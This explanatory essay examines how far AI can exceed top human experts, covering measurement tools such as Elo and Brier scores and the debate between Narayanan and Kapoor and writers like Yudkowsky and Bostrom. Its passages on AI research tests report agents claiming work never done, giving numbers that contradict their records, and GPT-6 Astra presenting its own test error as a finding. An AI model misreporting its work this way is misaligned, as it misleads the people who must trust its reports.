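# How far above the best human experts AI performance can go, field by field

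## What the question is and how performance above human level is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task when it performs better than the best people. AI systems have reached this level in several fields, but how far they can exceed the best people seems to differ a great deal from task to task. Chess engines beat every human player so reliably that the engine tester Pohl (2026) no longer relates their ratings to human ones. The best AI forecasters of world events are about level with the best people. In a tournament on the prediction site Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots, but the margin was too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

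The forecasting bots may be where chess engines were in the late 1990s, and may go on to far surpass the professionals as the engines did. Or the professionals may already forecast about as well as anyone could, because so much of what happens in the world is unpredictable, and the bots may have reached the same limit. To tell which is true, we need to know the best possible performance, which a table of who beat whom doesn't show.

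In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems get, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such a limit requires a way to measure how far a system is above people, and few good measures exist.

### Headroom and the kinds of ceiling

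The *ceiling* of a task is the best possible performance on it. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since any attentive adult can play it without a mistake. Chess has headroom, since engines play it better than the best humans.

In a game like chess, logic limits how well anyone can play. Every position is either won for one side or drawn if both sides play without error, so a player who never lets a win slip to a draw, or a draw to a loss, cannot do better against an equally careful opponent. In forecasting, the limit is chance. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and some part of politics, markets and war is similarly unpredictable. The error that remains even for a forecaster who knows everything knowable at the time is called the *irreducible error*. In work on material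 things, the limits are physical. For example, an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, cannot convert molecules faster than they drift into it, however well someone designs it.

More than one of these limits can apply to the same field. A perfect strategy for chess logically exists, but computing it from the opening position might take more time or energy than physics allows. In that case, the best achievable play would be less than perfect.

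Scores on a test can stop rising before performance on the underlying task reaches its limit. When everyone scores 100%, the test has no harder questions left, though much better performance on the task may still be possible. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives the example of competition mathematics and programming, where people and AI systems both get perfect marks on the hardest tests that people take, so the marks no longer separate a very good contestant from something far stronger. Scores can also stop rising below 100% if the answer key contains errors, because a system loses marks for correct answers that the key has wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that some benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) have high error rates.

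### Which people to compare with

Headroom is measured from the best human performance, so it depends on which *human reference level* is used: the average expert, the best individual, the best team, or the best team with its tools. A system can be above one of these and well below another. In the Metaculus tournament, the team of ten bots was level with the team of ten professionals, but four of the professionals individually outranked every bot.

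ForecastBench, another forecasting test, compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a tested record of forecasting world events far better than most. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called this a bit unfair to the AI systems, because it compares one model with a crowd, and the median of a crowd usually does better than most of its members. The institute runs the test, and its later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the median as a human reference point that AI systems may yet exceed.

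Benchmark designers disagree about whom to recruit for a human baseline, and about whether to recruit anyone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. That sample suits the question of whether a system has the general abilities of an ordinary adult, but it is little help in measuring headroom, which starts from the top of the human range. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline. Its designers argue that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the modelers are, how long they get and whether a colleague reviews their work first, and that none of these has a standard setting. The same objection applies to almost any comparison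 with experts, because giving them a second week and a reviewer will change the gap.

Some skills are hard to define even after choosing which people to compare the AI with. For persuasion, *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* asks whether the aim is to change what people say or what they do, how significant the action is, and whether the listeners know they are talking to an AI. A system might beat every human fundraiser at getting people to give five dollars and still do worse than people at getting someone to join a monastery.

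### People on the Epoch capability scale

One attempt to put groups of people and AI systems on a single scale builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, who wanted to compare AI models that had never taken the same tests. They assume that each model has a single capability number C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the model's score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and set the arbitrary zero point at the difficulty of one common-sense test. On this scale, GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, of 2025, has 2.65. The research group Epoch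 AI, which maintains the scale, has since renumbered it, so OpenAI's o3 model is now at about 147 instead of about 2.5.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treats each group of people as another model, using human scores from earlier studies. It first removes eight benchmarks that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models, then refits the equation using the older numbering.

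| Group | Estimated capability | Main scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers: 34.5% on a broad exam (MMLU), 88.4% on school science |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on hard science questions outside their field (GPQA Diamond), 40% on competition mathematics, 96.8% on school mathematics |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 69.7% and 81.2% on the same science questions within their field; an estimated 89.8% on MMLU |
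| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), 79.6% on finance tasks |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on a geography test (GeoBench), 90% on competition mathematics |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, the same as the domain expert. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, scoring 2.81 in this version, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

The groups rank in the expected order, but the distances between them are much less reliable. The top-performer level rests on two scores, one from a leading player of the geography test and one from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the two committee scores is actually the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other. The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on the four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

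The curve also flattens near a perfect score, so small differences in score there correspond to large differences in estimated ability. On a benchmark with α = 1, a score of 90% puts a test-taker 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99% puts them 4.6 units above it. That difference of 2.4 units is larger than the distance in the table from the average human to the domain expert. A few careless mistakes by one gold medalist, or a few errors in the answer key, could therefore shift the top level a long way. The lab projected that AI models would reach that level around October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028, but the range doesn't include uncertainty about where the level itself is.

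The single scale also breaks down when the eight benchmarks are put back in. The average human then ranks above the domain expert, mostly because researchers had tested crowd workers on common-sense puzzles and experts on hard science. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab acknowledges this, and also that closed-ended questions leave out the ambiguity and long, repeated effort of real professional work.

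A more basic problem for measuring headroom is that the scale has no top, since the curve reaches 100% only when C is infinite. The method can place a gold medalist at 4.53, but it can't show whether the best possible performance is 5 or 50.

### Elo ratings and Brier scores

Games need no question bank, because the players test each other. The *Elo rating*, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns results into numbers such that the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player leads by d rating points, that player's expected score per game is

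E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76. With a lead of 800 points, E = 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games, the weaker player should then score about one point, which could be one win or two draws.

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by game results. Chess engines now play other engines, so Pohl fixes the engine Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because no realistic human rating exists for it. Subtracting the world champion's rating from 3905 would therefore give a figure with no clear meaning. Large rating gaps are also hard to measure. A lead of 1,200 points means an expected score of 0.999, or one lost point in a thousand games, while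 a lead of 800 means about one in a hundred, and a tester has to tell these apart. Odds games reduce this problem by giving the stronger side a handicap, such as a missing piece, which brings the results closer to even.

For forecasts the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

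The Brier score is the mean of (f − o)² over all forecasts, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

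The formula also shows where irreducible error enters. Let p be the probability that a forecaster who knew everything knowable would give to an event. The expected score of someone who forecasts f is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No amount of skill can remove the p(1 − p) part of the score. If p is 0.7, that part is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.01 to it. This forecaster can improve by only 0.01, even though the total of 0.22 is close to what someone with no information would get. In practice nobody knows p, so the size of the irreducible part is hard to settle for real events.

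A Brier score can't be interpreted without knowing the questions. Even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are like "will the sun rise tomorrow", an example Alexander gives in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). We can only compare forecasters with each other. Including groups whose abilities we already understand, such as members of the public or intelligence analysts, gives some absolute sense of the forecasters' skill.

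### Why expert graders cannot measure what exceeds them

Much of the evidence on AI in medicine, science and the professions comes from tests rather than from contests or events. Experts write the correct answers, and the AI system earns marks for matching them. Manheim argues that this method stops working once AI performance reaches about the experts' own level.

Around 1970, the chess program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Someone who wanted to track progress could have asked grandmasters to grade each new program's moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked the programs about correctly. By the late 1990s this method would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. Ten years later, when every engine was better than the best people, the grades would have been meaningless.

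Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans as showing cancer or not, and are right about 900 of them. Scored against these labels, a system that copies the doctors, mistakes included, gets 100%, while a system that is right about every scan gets 90% because it disagrees with the doctors on the 100 scans they got wrong. Anyone who chooses between the two systems by score will therefore choose the less accurate one.

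Manheim's medical cases differ in how well later outcomes can show whether the AI was right. If an AI system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, the patient may develop a visible tumour within a year, and anyone who checks the record can then see that the system was right. Treatment advice is harder to check. If the system recommends a drug that doctors believe would be harmful in that case, they will refuse to prescribe it, so there will be no outcome to show that the advice was good.

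The argument is strongest where graders only compare an answer with their own, and weaker where they can follow a demonstration. A grandmaster who dislikes an engine's move can play on from it and find out why it wins, and people can often recognise a solution they could never have produced. Oversight, meaning people's ability to judge AI work well enough to catch and correct its faults, depends a good deal on how far this kind of recognition extends.

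Statistics can recover part of what the expert labels lose. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use how often human annotators agree with one another to put an upper limit on their average accuracy. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, then two annotators must agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. In a large pool, the average accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of the average rate of agreement, so annotators who agree on 64% of cases are right at most 80% of the time on average. A model's agreement with the majority label gives a lower limit on its accuracy. If the model matches the majority on 85% of cases, it must be more accurate than the average annotator, even if nobody knows the true answers. With this method, Xu and colleagues found that several models for judging the sentiment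 of a sentence, or whether one sentence follows from another, were very probably superhuman.

"Superhuman" here means better than the average annotator, which is a low standard. The lower limit also relies on the assumption that, where the majority is wrong, the model chooses the right label more often than any particular wrong one. A model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes from their labels can violate this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a perfect model would match the majority only as often as the majority is right, so its certified accuracy cannot exceed the majority's. The method can therefore show that a model has passed the average annotator, but not by how much once the model is better than the majority.

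### Measures that work above the best people

Contests do not have this problem, since wins and losses between systems measure their relative strength. According to Manheim, that is how we know that chess programs became vastly better than the best grandmasters about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. A grandmaster who lost to them could not necessarily have said whether they were slightly or enormously stronger. Handicaps extend the method to opponents who would otherwise lose every game.

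Researchers can also measure performance above human level against later outcomes, such as who wins an election, whether a tumour appears or whether a car crashes. But these outcomes show performance only under the conditions that people allowed. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but as Manheim observes, they keep to the speed limit, so we don't learn whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

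Text supplies a huge number of outcomes of this kind, because each prediction of the next word can be checked against the actual word. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes a proposal to base industry limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text without requiring an expert to grade it. It is much less clear what a given improvement in perplexity means for medicine or engineering. Text also has its own irreducible error, since even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word.

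Open problems give another kind of evidence. When an AI system solves a mathematical problem that people had tried and failed to solve, and a proof checker (a program, such as Lean, that verifies every step of a formally written proof) accepts the solution, the result doesn't depend on expert judgment. It is stronger evidence that the system is far above people if they had tried hard to solve the problem, so a problem that hundreds of specialists had worked on for fifty years is much better evidence than one that three people had looked at.

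Where quality is equal, one can still compare time or cost. If a system does in an hour what takes a good team a month, the ratio between the two times is meaningful because time has a true zero, which capability scores lack. *MBABench-2.0* makes roughly this kind of comparison by estimating how long a human modeler would need for each spreadsheet. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score tracks the logarithm of the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. Greater speed does not imply higher quality, though, and a system that makes a thousand mediocre forecasts in a minute still hasn't made a good one.

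Performance in games, forecasting, persuasion, mathematics and protein design can be measured without relying on an expert's opinion. The rules of a game determine who won, and researchers check forecasts against what happened. In persuasion studies, listeners rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after hearing an argument, and researchers measure the change in percentage points. Proof checkers test proofs, and laboratories measure whether a designed protein binds or folds. Persuasion is the weakest of these cases because what people later do may not match what they report.

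These fields are therefore a convenient sample of human work, not a random one. Teaching, management, legal advice and the choice of a medical treatment have no comparable way to score performance. This selection could bias estimates of AI's lead over people in either direction. AI developers can train a system against a clear score, so the lead may well be largest in fields that have one. But people also learn from clear results. A chess player finds out the same afternoon that a plan was bad, while a manager may never find out. Experts who get so little feedback could be further from the best possible performance in their field than any grandmaster is, which would leave AI more room to surpass them.

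## The case that top experts are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has little room to surpass trained people at most tasks outside games. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. The argument takes up one short passage of the essay, which also covers how slowly people and organisations adopt new tools, what work people would do alongside advanced AI, the risks of AI, and policy.

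### Why chess may be a misleading example

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, which they attribute to the game's need for long chains of fast calculation, since people calculate slowly. A person paired with an engine can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. But they argue that few real-world tasks reward speed in this way. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole.

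Narayanan and Kapoor think chance limits performance in many other tasks, where irreducible error is high and trained people are already close to that limit. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary that they reviewed in draft, gives the example of an election. So many factors affect the result, and interact so chaotically, that even a brain the size of a data center could not predict it with much more confidence than people do today. If most important problems are like this, we shouldn't expect AI to become uncannily good at business strategy or at picking which AI research to pursue.

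Suppose the best human team has a Brier score of 0.16 on a set of election questions. If the irreducible part of that score is 0.15, a perfect forecaster would beat the team by only 0.01, however intelligent it was. If the irreducible part is 0.05, it would beat the team by 0.11. We can't determine which case is true from the team's score alone. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the first is closer to the truth, but this is a judgment, and they don't estimate the irreducible part.

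### The two predictions and their conditions

They do commit to two predictions. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest.

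Because the comparison is with trained people, an AI that beat only members of the public at forecasting would not count against the first prediction. If an AI clearly beat the best individual forecasters, that would be evidence against the prediction, though Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to teams, whose members' errors partly cancel out. They do not list the simple tools they have in mind, but a program that averages the members' forecasts or corrects for overconfidence would presumably qualify. The limit to simple tools matters because a team that could use the AI forecaster itself could copy every forecast and never lose, so no result could refute the prediction.

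The events also have to be geopolitical, so better forecasts of the weather or a shop's sales don't count. And the lead has to be meaningful. With enough questions, a tester could show that a Brier score of 0.158 is reliably better than one of 0.160, but such a small difference would hardly change anyone's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, or by what date to judge their prediction. The near-tie between bots and professionals on Metaculus fits the prediction, but we would also see a near-tie if the bots were on their way to overtaking the professionals.

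The most important test of persuasion is whether it can get people to act against their own interest. Someone who agrees a little more with a tax policy after talking to a chatbot has given nothing up. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about an earlier study of how well language models persuade people, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after the conversation. Others had a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither kind shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, and the study acknowledges that its tests were not realistic in this respect.

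The same condition makes the second prediction very hard to test. A proper experiment would have to compare AI with skilled human manipulators at persuading people to actually harm themselves, and no ethics committee would approve it. Persuasion experiments mostly measure changes in opinion, so even a large AI lead in them would not refute the prediction. Evidence might have to come from records of fraud, which don't provide a controlled comparison. Irreducible error is also a less natural idea here than in forecasting, because the obstacle is a person with good reasons to refuse rather than chance.

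Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that it is hard to decide how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses. One is poor calibration, where events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen more or less often than that. If an AI's lead over a team of forecasters were no larger than the accuracy the team lost to poor calibration, it's unclear whether this would refute the prediction, since a simple tool could have fixed the mistake. Another is limited patience. A chatbot that wins people over because it keeps arguing long after a person would stop has an advantage over human persuaders, but perhaps not the kind Narayanan and Kapoor meant.

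### People with tools, and intelligence versus power

The mention of tools comes from a broader argument about which humans AI should be compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

Comparing an AI working alone with people who can consult it is sensible for deciding who should do a job, since those are usually the real alternatives, but it is much less useful for measuring how far AI can surpass human experts. People who can consult an AI can always do at least as well as it does by deferring to it, even in chess, where engines are far stronger than unaided players. The comparison would therefore show no lead for the AI, however far it advanced. The forecasting prediction avoids this problem only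 because it limits the team to simple tools.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, nearly all because of knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the concern should be AI systems gaining power, and that people can prevent this even if the systems become very capable. For example, an organisation can give an AI system access only to what it needs for its task, audit it, and have it shut down automatically when it crosses a set limit.

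The distinction between intelligence and power is more of a fallback argument, that people might keep control of AI even if it could far surpass experts. It doesn't show that experts are near the limit. The historical example even counts somewhat against that view. If people with the same brains have improved so much through better knowledge and tools, then the best people of earlier centuries were far below what was possible at many tasks, and the best people of today may be too.

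A third argument concerns how AI would learn things people don't already know. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new knowledge in medicine or economic policy to require experiments on people and organisations, which societies will rightly limit. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in such fields, but it gives little evidence of where that progress would end.

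Second Thoughts raises a different objection, that quality may not matter most. Even if AI never made a better judgment than a good human expert, millions of copies working at computer speed could have a large effect. Both predictions could still be true, because they concern how good a forecast or an attempt at persuasion can be, not how many a machine can produce.

### Whether the predictions can fail

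The predictions have no threshold, no deadline and an allowance of unknown size for human weaknesses, so they could be criticized as impossible to refute. The essay partly answers this objection. The authors say that they aim to set out a worldview, and that they are describing what they see as the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. They also say that they tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and they admit that these two predictions need to be more precise.

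Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave a more general reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The core of their thesis, they explained, is that a long causal chain leads from better AI to effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it, above all when they decide how to use the technology. Anyone who shares this view accepts the thesis, whatever specific effects they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor added that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they themselves called it "a very weak claim".

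The reply makes the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* easier to defend, but it also separates that thesis from the claim about human limits. If an AI system beat the best teams of forecasters by a wide margin on elections and wars for three years running, the forecasting prediction would have failed on any reasonable reading, but there would still be just as many steps between AI capability and social effects. People can therefore accept the thesis without believing that experts are near the limit, and evidence of slow adoption doesn't show that AI has little room to surpass experts.

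### The position in November 2026

By late 2026 the emphasis had moved further in this direction. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out the four theses behind it. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology with large potential benefits. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society should defend itself against AI risks in many ways and pay much more attention to resilience, with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as only one complement to it.

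None of the four theses requires a low ceiling on AI performance, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The "missing quadrant" of the title is a corner of a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For instance, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they then ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

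The two essays also differ in how they treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought this might be possible but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues put measuring progress towards it first on their research agenda. They doubt most existing measurements because these use tasks where success is easy to check. AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance there and on open-ended work.

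### How AI does on open-ended work

Their own evidence comes from tests in which AI systems try to do a whole research project. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (Huxiu, 2026), a reprinted article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes one such test by Kapoor's team. An AI system built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

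The engineering went well. The system ran hundreds of experiments, produced a credible review of earlier work and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and narrowed its conclusions until little was left of them. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some outside experts thought tighter controls around the model would fix part of this. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different approach harshly. Still, these faults don't look like matters of taste.

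Other tests of AI research had similar results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories provided unpublished research directions and set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

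That last result complicates the division between checkable and open-ended tasks. The agents had a clear number to improve, and anyone could check their progress, but they still did badly. The difficulty may lie in coming up with a good idea, which can be an open-ended problem even when the result is easy to score.

Epoch AI ran a broader test on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

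According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders held AI work to the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not show that they are 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

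The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from, but it crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. A human designer made a clean, simple chart.

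These results support the claim that AI is weaker on open-ended work, but a single round of testing can't show that the gap is growing. The results also don't show that experts are near the limit, because the tests compare AI with people and don't measure how much better than people it is possible to be. Epoch's scale stops at the standard of a good employee, so a model that did the work far better than any employee would score the same 100% as one that just met that standard.

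The gap is also closing on some tasks. Hong (2026) retested Epoch's tasks with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their work.

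## The case that top experts are far from the limit

Many writers on AI think machines will pass the best human performance and keep improving. Human thinking is limited by the size of the skull, the speed of nerve cells and the length of a working life, and these limits have little to do with how well a task can be done. On this view, AI could far exceed the best experts in most fields, including the open-ended work it still does badly.

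### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made this case in 2008 in *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and a long stretch above Einstein. A chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two humans was the genius, and their brains have the same parts and therefore nearly the same design.

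Yudkowsky used planet-sized brains from science fiction to illustrate the range of intelligence above humans, and conceded that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. The essay's better argument is that human brains evolved to hunt deer and argue over who gets the meat. Even with trillions of connections, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If Einstein did physics with a brain so badly suited to it, a machine built for physics could presumably do much better.

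The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared the physicist Ed Witten with Kanzi, an ape that had learned 200 word symbols. The differences between their brains are small enough to have evolved in about 250,000 generations, so Bostrom argued that further small changes might matter just as much. He expected AI to take many years to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", but to pass Witten moments later.

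The talk does not separate the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly from the claim that there is a lot of room above it. Either could be true without the other. AI could cross the range quickly and reach a limit just above it, or take fifty years to cross it and then keep improving for another fifty.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has checked the claim about speed against history. According to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the engine Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person has achieved. Crossing the human range therefore took about 49 years. The group compiled similar histories in Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human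 range in English draughts*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about a strategy video game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), about sorting photographs by subject.

| Task | Time to cross the human range | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years (1957 to 2006) | 14 years |
| Go | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | 3 years |
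| English draughts | About 38 years (about 1956 to 1994) | 13 years, ending in perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level | About 2 years |
| Image classification | 3 years, from untrained to trained people | 5 years |

AI took decades to cross the range of human performance except in image classification, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow range. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts concludes that the range seems wide compared with the space below it. Part of this width comes from practice rather than differences between brains, since champions have studied for thousands of hours more than beginners. AI Impacts notes that most of its examples are board games, and it does not address how far above the human level performance could go.

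Chess engines gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years before 2006, or 43 a year. They then gained about 47 a year until July 2020, when the best engine was rated 3558. The early ratings are rough, and engine and human ratings don't quite share a scale, but progress didn't appear to slow near the level of the best people. It should have if grandmasters had been close to perfect play.

AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations could explain why people with such similar brains differ so much in skill. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse. If differences in skill come from faults of this kind, they would be weak evidence of how hard it is to improve on the best people. Scott Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw these histories, discusses another explanation in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the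 blog Slate Star Codex. People may play chess on a brain built for something else. They would then be like a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a very slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks.

That would suggest AI has a lot of room to surpass the best humans in chess and formal proof, and less in things people evolved to do, such as persuading each other. But Alexander saw driving as a problem for this explanation, because it uses the abilities to see and move that brains are built for, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

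### What software can do that brains cannot

Bostrom uses physics to argue that performance can go above the human level. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while a nerve cell fires perhaps 200 times. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, and signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* adds that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once.

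Software is also easy to copy. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its best one may have to wait twenty years, while a company can copy a trained AI model as soon as it has the hardware. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copying among the advantages of digital minds, along with the ability to share skills directly and redesign their own algorithms.

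It is less clear how much these advantages improve answers. A transistor does much less than a nerve cell, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, separates speed and numbers from quality, the ability to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. A thousand copies of a good forecaster with a year to think still couldn't predict a coin toss. Averaging their forecasts would also help less than averaging those of a thousand different people, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

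Speed is useful for more than fast reactions, so it seems to help with more tasks than Narayanan and Kapoor would say. A forecaster who thinks a thousand times faster can read every local newspaper before an election and test hundreds of explanations for a shift in the polls by the same deadline as everyone else. Whether that improves the forecast depends on how much of the result could be known in advance.

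The best person at a task is only the best of those who took it up, which is a simpler reason to doubt that top experts are near the limit. If ten times as many people played chess, the champion would probably be stronger, but perfect play would be the same. Something like this has already happened in forecasting. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that in 2010 people would probably have thought professional superforecasters were near the maximum. Then more people took up forecasting, and Samotsvety, a team of the best of them with good tools, consistently beat ordinary superforecasters.

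### Who holds the view now

Alexander sees about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people, rather than level off at or slightly above them. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film earnings by only 3 to 6%. Reeves thinks the simple models may already have been close to the limit. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain, so even a big advance in forecasting would look small there. Other questions may leave more room for improvement, since someone who fully understood AI and economics might know nearly everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050.

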